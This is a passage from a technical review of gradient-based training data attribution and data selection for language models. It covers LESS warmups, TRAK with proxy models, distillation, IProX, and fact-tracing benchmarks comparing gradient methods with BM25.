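| Pool | 4,656 Wikipedia passages | About 270,000 instructions from four collections |
| Target | More text from the same source | Benchmarks with no obvious match in the pool |
| Share kept | 60% | 5% |
| Outcome | Loss on the examples used for scoring | Benchmark performance on separate questions |
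| Curvature correction | Yes, in TRAK | No |
| Pretrained scores compared with random | Better | About the same |

The outcome measure favours the GPT-2 experiment because gradients predict changes in loss, and Xia and colleagues warn that a lower loss does not always mean better answers. But this cannot fully explain the difference in results, because the scores from warmed-up models are also based on predicted changes in loss, and they improved accuracy on all three benchmarks.

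The data are probably a larger part of the explanation. GPT-2 learned to continue ordinary text, and fine-tuning on WikiText-2 trains it to do more of the same. Malladi and colleagues found that a pretrained model's gradients are a good guide to fine-tuning when the model can already nearly do the task. Instruction tuning changes the task more. A base model has to learn to answer requests in a set format, and nearly every example in the pool teaches it to do so.

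If all the gradients share a large component, it can hide the differences between examples. Suppose a gradient has three entries, for the answer format, the target skill and an unrelated skill. The target example has gradient (3, 1, 0). Candidate P teaches only the format, with gradient (3, 0, 0), while candidate Q also teaches both skills, with gradient (3, 1, 2). The cosine with the target is 0.95 for P and 0.85 for Q, so LESS would rank P higher, even though only Q teaches the target skill. If a warmup shrinks the format entry to 0.3 in all three gradients, the cosine falls to 0.29 for P and 0.46 for Q, so Q would rank higher.

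A curvature correction can have the same effect without a warmup. TRAK's matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which many training examples have large gradients. If the squares of the three entries average 9, 0.5 and 2 over the pool, and the entries are uncorrelated, the correction amounts to dividing each product of entries by the corresponding average. P then scores 1 and Q scores 3 at the original weights. This could be why the pretrained model's scores worked in the GPT-2 experiment and failed in the LESS experiment. Using TRAK to score the instruction pool at Llama-2-7B's original weights would test this hypothesis.

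Xia and colleagues more cautiously attribute the failure to a shift in the input distribution or to training dynamics. Using scores from several warmup checkpoints helped a lot, but a longer warmup helped only a little, so they infer that the gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning and much less afterwards.

This does not refute the kernel argument, which requires only that the output gradients stay fixed. Residuals can change greatly as the model learns the format, so the gradients LESS uses can change even if the kernel does not. Xia and colleagues make this point. They could not check the kernel directly because the full kernel for generated text is too large to compute.

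### How much warmup is enough?

Later experiments on LESS-style selection mostly vary the length of the warmup. *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-2-7B and almost the same pool but kept only 0.5% of the data, or 1,350 examples. Its method also penalises similar gradients among the selected examples to limit near-duplicates.

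Zhao and colleagues varied the warmup from 0.5% to 10% of the pool. MMLU accuracy rose steadily with warmup size, but going from 5% to 10% added only 0.6 points. With a 0.5% warmup, the selected data did worse than random data, which they attribute to noisy gradients. At the batch size that Xia and colleagues used, four epochs on 1,350 examples take only about 42 steps, so Adam's averages would also be computed from very few batches. A very short warmup could then be worse than none, because it replaces plain gradients with badly estimated Adam updates.

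That result needs some caution because even scores from a properly warmed-up model can fail to clearly beat random selection, at least when the selection is this small. At this budget, the random selections varied with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and ordinary LESS with a 5% warmup barely beat them on MMLU (45.2 against 45.0). LESS did better on the other two benchmarks, with 50.2 against 48.4 on TyDiQA and 38.3 against 35.7 on BBH.

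A much shorter warmup can be enough if the scores are updated later. *ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared LESS with Dynamic, which trains for 20 steps, selects data for the first epoch, and selects again at the start of every later epoch. The pool combined eight datasets, and the benchmarks included school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

| Selection method | MMLU | TyDiQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
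|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.3 | 48.5 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| LESS | 47.0 | 53.2 | 27.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 |
| Dynamic | 47.8 | 57.6 | 27.5 | 19.2 | 38.0 |

These results are for Llama-2-7B. Dynamic's higher average is evidence that scores go out of date during training, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the first selection, because three more selections followed it.

A variant of LESS in the same paper is more informative about early gradients. Wang and colleagues grouped the pool into 150 clusters by gradient similarity after only 20 steps, then used the clusters to decide which examples to score at LESS's four later checkpoints. Scoring 20% of the pool this way gave an average of 36.8, slightly above ordinary LESS, whereas scoring a random 20% gave 34.6. The early gradients were evidently good enough to narrow the search, though the final scores came from a longer warmup.

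On Qwen2.5-3B, a newer model from Alibaba, the advantage over random selection was smaller. On TyDiQA, LESS scored 66.8 and Dynamic scored 67.3, against 64.5 for random selection. On HumanEval, LESS scored 36.9 and Dynamic scored 40.0, against 38.4 for random selection. The HumanEval results varied by more than a point between seeds, so only the TyDiQA gains are clear. A warmup does not guarantee useful scores on a newer model either.

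Steps are not a good unit for comparing warmups because batch sizes differ. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), a study of when old gradients can be reused, warmed up Qwen3-4B-Base for 132 steps on a random 7% of Dolly, which is about 1,050 examples, or eight per step. The study treats comparisons that start from step 40 as unstable and takes its stored gradients from step 80. The first 40 steps cover only about 320 examples, which would take fewer than three steps at the batch size of 128 in the LESS experiment.

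Some methods use the warmup mainly to initialise Adam's running averages. *Beyond Similarity* (2025) describes its warmup as a way to initialise the optimiser's momentum, and reuses the momentum accumulated over four epochs to score new data. Xia and colleagues' comparison suggests that this is the less important function of a warmup, because plain gradients did nearly as well as Adam's updates once the model had trained.

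### Newer uses of gradients without a warmup

*LESSER* (2026) provides the strongest recent support for scoring data at a model's original weights. It selects data with the base model, using only the gradients of the output layer. In 80-step training runs, data selected by LESSER had produced a median of 84% of its own largest reduction in loss on the target examples by step 10, compared with 82% for LESS and 35% for random data.

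These percentages measure how quickly each method improved, because each is relative to the largest reduction the same method achieved. They do not show which method reached the lowest loss, or whether a warmup would have helped. They do fit the theory well, since gradients at the starting weights should be most accurate for the first few steps. If most of the benefit of selection comes in those steps, later changes in the gradients matter less.

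*LESSER* also found that the two methods chose largely different examples, but batches of their selected data pushed the full model in similar directions. The number of examples two selections share is therefore a poor test of whether they are equally good. Pretrained and fine-tuned GPT-2 may likewise have chosen different passages that had similar effects.

A related problem is choosing a whole dataset instead of individual examples. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, trained small "student" models on answers to mathematics problems written by larger "teacher" models. They wanted to know which of 15 teachers would be best for a given student before any training. Their score, GRACE, uses only the pretrained student's gradients on a small sample of each teacher's answers. It splits the sample into $C$ parts and computes

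$$\text{GRACE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\text{Tr}\big(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is the average outer product of the gradients in part $i$, a matrix that measures how large they are in each direction. $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ is the same kind of matrix for the other parts, computed from gradients scaled to equal length, with a small constant added so that its inverse exists. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A low score is good and means that the student's gradients are small and do not point in directions that are rare in the rest of the sample.

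GRACE had a rank correlation of up to 0.86 with the students' accuracy after training. Choosing a teacher by GRACE improved a student's performance by up to 7.4% compared with choosing the teacher that was best at the problems. Panigrahi and colleagues adapted LESS-style influence scores to the same task, but the scores did not predict the results well.

This pattern resembles the contrast between TRAK on GPT-2 and plain gradients on Llama-2-7B. In both cases, the score that worked at pretrained weights included the inverse of a matrix built from the data's gradients, and the score without one did poorly. The parallel is loose, because GRACE does not use the target examples and averages over many answers, which cancels much of the noise in individual gradients. It can identify a good teacher without being able to identify which of that teacher's answers are worth keeping.

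## Can scores from a different model stand in for the target model's?

The proxy models in this section were all trained on the target dataset or a sample of it, so results with them show whether scores transfer between models, not whether attribution works without training. Both questions matter to someone who lacks the resources to train the target model, because they can either skip training or train a smaller model.

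### Proxies for images, music and text

Zhang and colleagues picked three target models: ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, a Music Transformer on the MAESTRO collection of piano music, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. For each target, they trained several proxies on the same data, computed TRAK scores with them, and computed the LDS against 50 retrained copies of the target. They used a proxy identical to the target as a control.

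They also trained a second version of each proxy by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate another model's output probabilities.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Identical model | 1 | 0.3235 | 0.3316 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 with fewer channels | 0.25 | 0.2835 | 0.3124 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.2118 | 0.2077 |
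| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 with twice as many blocks | 2.28 | 0.2773 | 0.2695 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.0994 | 0.1050 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.1367 | 0.1181 |
| ResNet-9 | Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.0515 | 0.0661 |
| Music Transformer | Identical model (6 layers) | 1 | 0.4578 | 0.4557 |
| Music Transformer | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.4480 | 0.4540 |
| Music Transformer | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.2872 | 0.2996 |
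| GPT-2 | Identical model | 1 | 0.1689 | 0.1668 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.1645 | 0.1676 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.1039 | 0.1003 |

TinyResNet has about 73,000 weights, while ResNet-9 has 4.8 million. Both are residual networks, in which each block adds its input to its output. The plain convolutional network has no such connections, and its LDS was lower than TinyResNet's even though it has nearly four times as many weights. The multilayer perceptron, which treats an image as a flat list of pixels, did no better than logistic regression.

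Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should come from the same architecture family as the target and that its size matters much less. Two rows of the table do not fit this conclusion well. ResNet-18 is a residual network like the target and has about as many weights as the ResNet-9 with extra blocks, yet it did worse than the plain convolutional network. Someone who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could easily have chosen it. The nine-layer Music Transformer differs from its target only by having three more layers, yet it did much worse than the control.

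Zhang and colleagues explain the ResNet-18 result by saying that the deeper ResNet-9 resembles the target more closely. Alternatively, TRAK may work badly on their ResNet-18 whatever the target. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) left out TRAK's matrix $Q$ because many of the paper's models were so confident that the entries of $Q$ fell to zero, which drastically reduced the LDS. A large network trained on 2,500 photographs of cats and dogs could easily become that confident.

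This is only a guess, because the deeper ResNet-9 is nearly as large and did not collapse. One test would be to compute the LDS of ResNet-18's own scores on retrained copies of ResNet-18. A low LDS would mean the problem was the scores themselves rather than the mismatch with ResNet-9.

### Why copying the outputs hardly helped

An outsider who can query a withheld model but cannot see its weights can use distillation, which trains the proxy on a mixture of the true labels and the target's output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues gave the target's outputs 99% of the weight for the image models and 90% for the others. They kept only the proxies for which distillation had worked, meaning those whose outputs on the test set had moved closer to the target's.

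The attribution scores barely improved. Across the 15 proxies with results, the LDS rose for eight, fell for six and stayed the same for one, and the average rise was 0.003. The largest gain was 0.029, for the ResNet-9 with fewer channels. For comparison, distilling the target into an identical copy changed the LDS by 0.008.

Zhang and colleagues point out that two models can have almost the same decision boundary but very different gradients. Suppose model A computes $ax_1+bx_2$ and model B computes $ax_1+bx_2+cx_1x_2$, with $a=b=1$ and $c=0$. They give the same output for every input, so distilling one into the other would change neither. But the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is $(x_1,x_2)$ in A and $(x_1,x_2,x_1x_2)$ in B.

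| Training input | Gradient product with test input (1, 1) in A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| P = (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Q = (2, 2) | 4 | 8 |

If training examples P and Q have equal residuals, P has the larger effect on the test input in model A, and Q has the larger effect in model B. TRAK's curvature correction cancels differences in how the two models scale their gradients, but it cannot remove a gradient entry that only one of them has.

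The weight $c$ is zero in the finished model, but training on a different subset of the data could make it nonzero, and then A and B would disagree. Distillation copies the outputs of one finished model. Those outputs contain little information about how they would change if the training data changed, which is what LDS depends on. Query access alone is therefore of little use to, for example, a musician who wants to know how much her recordings influenced a withheld model.

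### Language models of different sizes

Khaddaj and colleagues first tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models in the same way, which is a simpler question than attribution. They trained models on each of ten datasets, such as Wikipedia articles, books, scientific papers and Markdown files. Selection algorithms had produced four of the ten, including one made of the examples predicted to do the most harm. They then compared the small and large models' losses on six test sets.

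The large model had 760 million weights and the main proxy had 57 million. Each trained on a number of tokens proportional to its size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a proxy 13 times smaller used about 175 times less. (An appendix describes the small model in the same comparison as having 82 million weights and using 85 times less compute, so the exact ratio is uncertain.)

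The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the large model's loss that a straight-line fit to the small model's loss explains.

| Test set | What it contains | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web text | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | Text from many sources | 0.89 |
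| SQuAD | Questions about a given passage | 0.65 |

The smallest proxy had about 40 million weights and used 370 times less compute than the large model. Its losses tracked the large model's closely on four of the six test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Small models' losses correlated strongly with the large model's even on HellaSwag and COPA (a test of cause and effect), where the small models answered no better than chance.

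These correlations are across whole datasets that differ enormously. Two models can both do better on SQuAD after training on Wikipedia than on Markdown files, yet differ in which Wikipedia articles help them most. With only ten datasets, one outlier can also raise $R^2$ substantially. When Khaddaj and colleagues looked at single test questions instead of averages, the two model sizes agreed on the great majority of HellaSwag questions but on far fewer SQuAD questions.

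To test attribution itself, they computed TRAK scores with image classifiers, using ResNet-18s of different widths. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, scores from the largest network predicted its own retrained outputs with an LDS of 0.21. Scores from the smallest network, which has about 750 times fewer weights, predicted the largest network's outputs with an LDS of 0.19. On CIFAR-10 the LDS dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

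This test isolates the effect of size better than the one by Zhang and colleagues, because the networks differed only in width (the number of channels). Khaddaj and colleagues also used a scaling scheme called µP, which keeps the same learning rate suitable at every width. The ResNet-9 proxies changed depth as well as width, and the larger ones may have needed different training settings.

### Choosing pretraining data with a smaller model

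Khaddaj and colleagues then used proxies of 125, 350 and 760 million weights to select pretraining data for the 760-million model from a pool of 80 million text samples. They selected the samples with the best average TRAK scores on either LAMBADA or SQuAD. The data selected with each proxy clearly beat random data. The benefit began to shrink only once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's.

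Each 125-million-parameter proxy trained on only 2.7 billion of the pool's 160 billion tokens, or 1.7%, and TRAK averaged over three such models. At least 95% of the samples were therefore scored only by models that had never trained on them. Training on a random subset was evidently enough to score the rest of the pool, just as a warmup on 5% of the pool was enough for LESS.

Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that training these proxies also took only a small share of the total compute, 0.5% at 125 million weights and 2.6% at 760 million, because computing and projecting gradients for 80 million samples takes far more. The smaller proxy cut the total by a factor of six, almost entirely because each gradient took less compute.

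### Equally useful scores that disagree

Two models that chose equally good data often did not give similar scores. Khaddaj and colleagues compared the rankings directly.

| Setting | Pair of models | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 at 4 and 8 times normal width | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/4 and 8 times normal width | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/16 and 8 times normal width | 0.14 |
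| LAMBADA | 350 and 760 million weights | 0.28 |
| LAMBADA | 125 and 760 million weights | 0.16 |
| SQuAD | 350 and 760 million weights | 0.089 |
| SQuAD | 125 and 760 million weights | 0.054 |

Noise could explain much of this. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the same as the correlation between the smallest and largest models' scores on LAMBADA. Both sets would be equally useful for choosing data, although they would rank most individual samples differently.

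Real differences between sizes would also lower the correlation. Scoring the pool twice with models of the same size would separate the two causes, but the comparison does not include such a pair. Even so, the figures show that a ranking from a model six times smaller can't reliably identify which particular documents shaped a large language model's behaviour on SQuAD.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the most influential training passages changed with model size, across language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. The smallest model's passages often shared words with the prompt but had little to do with its meaning, while the largest model's tended to share the prompt's theme. The influence of English text on prompts in other languages also grew with model size.

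This evidence comes mostly from close reading of a limited number of prompts, so it is a poor guide to the average size of the change. But it does limit how far the results of Khaddaj and colleagues extend. Their largest language model, with 760 million weights, was slightly smaller than the smallest one in the Anthropic study. They found that data had consistent effects across model sizes, but models in that range may still rely mostly on shared wording. A proxy of that size could miss the more abstract connections that a model with 52 billion weights learns.

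### Proxies for choosing fine-tuning data

A mismatch between the scoring model and the target model seems to matter less in instruction tuning. Xia and colleagues also fine-tuned two other models on the data that LESS had chosen with Llama-2-7B. This data worked better than random data for both Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family, and Mistral-7B, which a different company had pretrained on its own data.

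This is evidence that the selection transfers, but only weak evidence that the scores do. Some instructions are useful to almost any model, for instance because their answers are clear and in the right format. A proxy that selects these will help many target models even if its scores capture nothing specific to any one of them.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, tried to make a proxy that does copy the target's gradients. Their method, IProX, compresses the target instead of starting from a separate small model. It still requires some training, because it first warms up the target on 5% of the pool, and it needs full access to the target's weights.

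If a layer with weight matrix $W$ receives the input $h$, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta h^\top$. The layer's contribution to a TracIn score for two examples is therefore

$$(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h').$$

The standard way to compress $W$ is to replace it with a product $AB$ of two thin matrices that matches the entries of $W$ as closely as possible. When Chen and colleagues did this to a small network, its loss hardly changed at moderate compression, but its influence scores quickly stopped resembling the original ones. As with distillation, the new model could behave like the original without having similar gradients.

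IProX instead chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise the average of

$$\big(\delta^\top (W-AB)\,h\big)^2,$$

where the expression inside the brackets is roughly the change in an example's loss that the compression causes. Errors then matter most in the directions that real inputs use and to which the loss is sensitive. Afterwards, IProX trains the compressed model briefly to match both the target's gradients and its outputs.

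Both steps helped in tests on Llama-3.2-3B with 70% compression. Replacing the special compression with the standard kind lowered the average benchmark score from 47.5 to 44.9. On TyDiQA, the score was 35.3 without the matching step, 37.7 with gradient matching alone, and 39.8 with both gradient and output matching. Output matching can apparently help when gradients are matched too. Chen and colleagues did not test output matching alone, the direct counterpart of distillation.

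The table gives each target model's average score on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA after fine-tuning on the 5% of Dolly that the scoring model ranked highest. The numbers in brackets are proxy sizes in billions of weights.

| Target | Target's own scores | Small model from the same family | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1) | 47.54 (1.3) | 48.97 (2.5) |
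| Gemma-3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1) | 45.65 (1.6) | 47.06 (3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7) | 64.18 (1.5) | 65.32 (3.1) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5) | 60.43 (3.3) | 61.62 (5.8) |

In all four cases, data selected with an ordinary small model from the same family gave results 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than data selected with the target. IProX's proxies did better than these small models, but they were usually larger. Where the sizes were close, the advantage was only 0.2 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen3. The comparison doesn't include random selection, so it's hard to tell how much any of the scores helped. Most of the differences come from TyDiQA, for which the method had nine example questions.

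For three of the four targets, data selected with the largest IProX proxy was better than data selected with the target. A proxy that only approximated the target's scores should beat the target only by luck. Chen and colleagues suggest that proxies sometimes select data that generalises better. If so, benchmark results are a poor measure of whether a proxy has preserved the target's influence scores, and IProX's name implies more than these results establish.

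On one GH200 graphics processor, scoring took about 90 minutes with the full Llama-3.2-3B and 40 minutes with the 1-billion-parameter model. IProX took between 43 and 51 minutes, including the time to build the proxy.

### Which mismatch costs most?

Dividing each proxy's LDS by that of the identical model puts the different mismatches on one scale.

| What differs from the target | Proxy | Share of LDS kept |
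|---|---|---|
| Fewer layers | Three-layer Music Transformer | 98% |
| Width only | ResNet-18 with about 750 times fewer weights, on ImageNet | 90% |
| Far fewer weights and fewer layers | TinyResNet | 65% |
| More layers | Nine-layer Music Transformer | 63% |
| Size and pretraining data | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 62% |
| No residual connections | Plain convolutional network | 42% |
| No convolutions | Multilayer perceptron | 16% |

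Changing the architecture hurts the scores most. Changing the size hurts them little if the proxy is a narrower or somewhat shallower version of the target, and the results for the two larger proxies with extra layers suggest that a smaller proxy is safer than a larger one. ResNet-18, at 31%, shows that sharing a family name with the target is not enough. These are mostly single measurements on small datasets, so the order of the middle rows could easily change.

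It is still unknown how much a difference in pretraining data harms attribution. TinyStories-GPT2-3M was pretrained on simple stories instead of web pages, but it is also 34 times smaller than GPT-2. TinyResNet, which had no pretraining, lost about as much LDS from a comparable reduction in size, so size alone could explain TinyStories-GPT2-3M's lower LDS. Mistral-7B improved when trained on data selected with Llama-2-7B, which suggests that selection can still work when the two models' pretraining data differ, though that improvement was in benchmark accuracy, not LDS.

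For a fine-tuned target, using the checkpoint it started from may matter more than using a model trained on the target dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pretrained GPT-2 had a slightly higher LDS (0.1821) than any of the fine-tuned GPT-2 proxies. Its lead over DistilGPT2 is small enough to be chance, but its lead over TinyStories-GPT2-3M probably isn't. If the target's starting checkpoint is public, scoring with it directly looks better than fine-tuning a much smaller substitute.

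## Do such scores find the documents behind a fact?

Fact tracing looks for the training documents from which a language model learned something it states, such as the city where a person died. Someone checking a false claim or crediting a source needs particular documents. Zhang and colleagues name fact tracing as an application of attribution methods but did not test it. Their LDS of 0.18 for pretrained GPT-2 doesn't show whether the scores can find those documents. LDS adds up thousands of scores at a time, so it can be well above zero even if the one passage that matters ranks poorly.

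Researchers mostly use two measures, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall@10. To calculate MRR, they divide 1 by the rank of the first correct document for each fact, then average the results over all facts. If that rank is 1 for one fact and 4 for another, and no correct document is found for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. Papers define recall@10 in different ways. Some use the share of a fact's correct documents that appear in the top ten, so a fact with 100 correct documents can't score above 10%. Others use the share of facts that have at least one correct document in the top ten.

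### Stating a fact and teaching it

A "correct" document can be one that states the fact, which a reader can check without looking at the model, or one that changed the model's answer, which depends on the particular training run. Park and colleagues define fact tracing in the second, causal sense, but the benchmark they used scores methods on finding texts that express the fact. A scoring model that was not trained on the data can find those texts by similarity alone, but it can find the texts that changed the answer only if its gradients resemble those of the actual training run.

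*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) gives an example in which the two goals probably lead to different documents. The paper's model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The gradient method's top passage was a biography of another Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second was a comment on a third Alemayehu's song, which has "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither passage mentions Shumye, but the model may have answered with Ethiopia's capital because the name is Ethiopian.

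A logistic regression can show how training might change the ranking. Suppose it predicts whether the answer is "Addis Ababa" from the words in a text, with one input per word. The query contains "Alemayehu", "Shumye" and "died". An invented obituary contains all three, while the song comment shares only "Alemayehu". Both documents have "Addis Ababa" as their answer. After training, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 for the query and the obituary, but only 0.4 for the song comment, because other song pages mention other cities.

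| Document | Inner product with query | Residual before training | Score before training | Residual after training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obituary | 3 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Song comment | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.03 |

The untrained model matches words and ranks the obituary first, which is right if the goal is to find a text that states the fact. The trained model ranks the song comment first because it has little left to learn from the obituary. One more training step on the song comment would raise the probability of the right answer more than a step on the obituary would. However, the obituary may have had a larger effect earlier in training, so neither score shows where the model learned its answer, whereas retraining without each document would.

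### Word matching against gradients

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first quantitative benchmark for finding the training documents behind a fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google language model with 580 million weights, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts with one name blanked out. They then asked the model about the same facts in different words. A training sentence counted as correct if it expressed the fact.

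The baseline was BM25, the word-matching formula from the LESS experiment. It gives rare words more weight, keeps long documents from scoring high just because they are long, and does not use the language model.

Computing gradients for all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too long. The gradient and embedding methods therefore ranked only the correct sentences and about 300 others, including BM25's top 100. This makes their results a best case, while BM25's results are the same as if it had searched the whole set.

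The table gives the MRR for two groups of facts. "Embeddings" compares the model's internal representations of two texts instead of their gradients.

| Method | Checkpoints used | Facts learned in fine-tuning | Facts learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| TracIn | Pretraining | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| TracIn | Fine-tuning | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings | Pretraining | 0.61 | 0.50 |
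| Embeddings | Fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.51 |

BM25 performed best in every case. For facts that mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, TracIn worked better with pretraining checkpoints than with fine-tuning ones. This is the closest published evidence for tracing facts with a model that was not trained on the target dataset, but mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia. The checkpoints came from steps 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300 of 80,000, so they had probably been trained on some of the sentences but not others.

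Akyürek and colleagues call the problem in the obituary example saturation, meaning that the gradients for a fact shrink once a model has learned it. This could explain why the fine-tuning checkpoints did worse on facts learned in fine-tuning. It doesn't explain why they did better on facts from pretraining, which the model had already learned when fine-tuning began. For both groups of facts, TracIn found more of the right sentences with checkpoints from the stage in which the model did *not* learn those facts. This is easier to explain if the benchmark mostly measures text similarity than if it measures which sentences the model learned the facts from.

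The choice of layer supports this reading. Both TracIn and embeddings worked best with the model's embedding layer, which stores a vector for each word or part of a word. A word's vector has a gradient of zero for any text that doesn't contain the word, so only shared words contribute to the dot product of two such gradients. This is also true when the weights are random, so an untrained network could trace some facts by matching words, though it would have no obvious advantage over BM25.

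Akyürek and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset, FTRACE-Synth, with 5,000 invented entities and 37 relations. Each entity has several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so word matching often fails. On this dataset, TracIn had an MRR of 1.00, against 0.88 for BM25, and 99.5% of its top ten sentences were correct, against 52% for BM25. Pretrained mT5 answered none of the dataset's questions, so its checkpoints would have provided a clean test of scoring with a model not trained on the dataset, but the paper reports results only for the fine-tuned model.

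BM25 also does worse on ordinary text when the wording changes. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall fell substantially after a program paraphrased the benchmark's questions. TracIn had a different weakness, which was that it tended to pick sentences with the same missing word as the query.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

In 2024, Chang and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, pretraining models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages totaling 160 billion tokens. Their gradient method, TrackStar, projects each gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales the result to unit length. The correction also reduces the parts of the gradient that all the queries share, such as those for the question's format. Storing the gradients for C4 took 87 terabytes.

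The researchers tested 5,415 facts on two sets of candidate passages, one containing 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and the other containing all of C4. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They call this increase a tail-patch score and average it over the top ten passages.

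| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text encoder) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko, a general-purpose text encoder, were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice as much effect on the model's answer as theirs. Even sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52% on the Wikipedia set, less than TrackStar's passages did.

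The tail-patch test favours gradient methods because a gradient product predicts what one more training step will do. The test also measures how the finished model responds to a passage, not what the passage did during training. Some of the passages TrackStar chose were irrelevant to the fact. Its top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*.

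As the models grew and trained on more tokens, TrackStar ranked passages that state the fact higher. Chang and colleagues infer that better models rely more on such passages. The trend suggests that an untrained model's gradients would be worst at finding them. The models were trained on C4, not on this set of Wikipedia sentences, so a model can trace facts in a dataset it did not train on. But C4 must state many of the same facts, so this test is very different from scoring facts that are new to the model.

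A method that does well on a small candidate set can fail on a large one. In Chang and colleagues' replication, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. They blame this mostly on applying the factor $Q$ to whole passages instead of single tokens, and on not scaling the gradients to unit length. An untrained model that did well on a few hundred candidates would still need to be tested on millions.

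### Removing facts and inventing them

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model can learn a fact without the sentences that state it. They trained a GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the corpus supports. Then they removed every sentence that mentions both entities of a fact the model had learned, and trained another model on the rest. For less common entities, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two.

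Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but the individual answers changed more than that. The first model got about 660 of the facts right. The second got 261 of those wrong and roughly 160 others right. It therefore still got about 60% of the first model's facts right, even though nearly all the sentences that could have stated them had been removed from its training data. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since the test offers at most 60 possible answers, and each model was trained only once. Still, a model can often get a fact right without the documents that state it.

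Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at the facts that the second model had lost, for which the removed sentences apparently did matter. With the best gradient method, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities. Most mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. Some of these may also have mattered, because a model can learn from them which answers are common. But gradients from a trained model don't establish which sentences taught it a fact, so scores from an untrained model would need an independent check too.

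In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of prior knowledge by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns the same value. With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 per function, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, a more elaborate influence function, fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced the share TRAK found to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because every function had a unique name.

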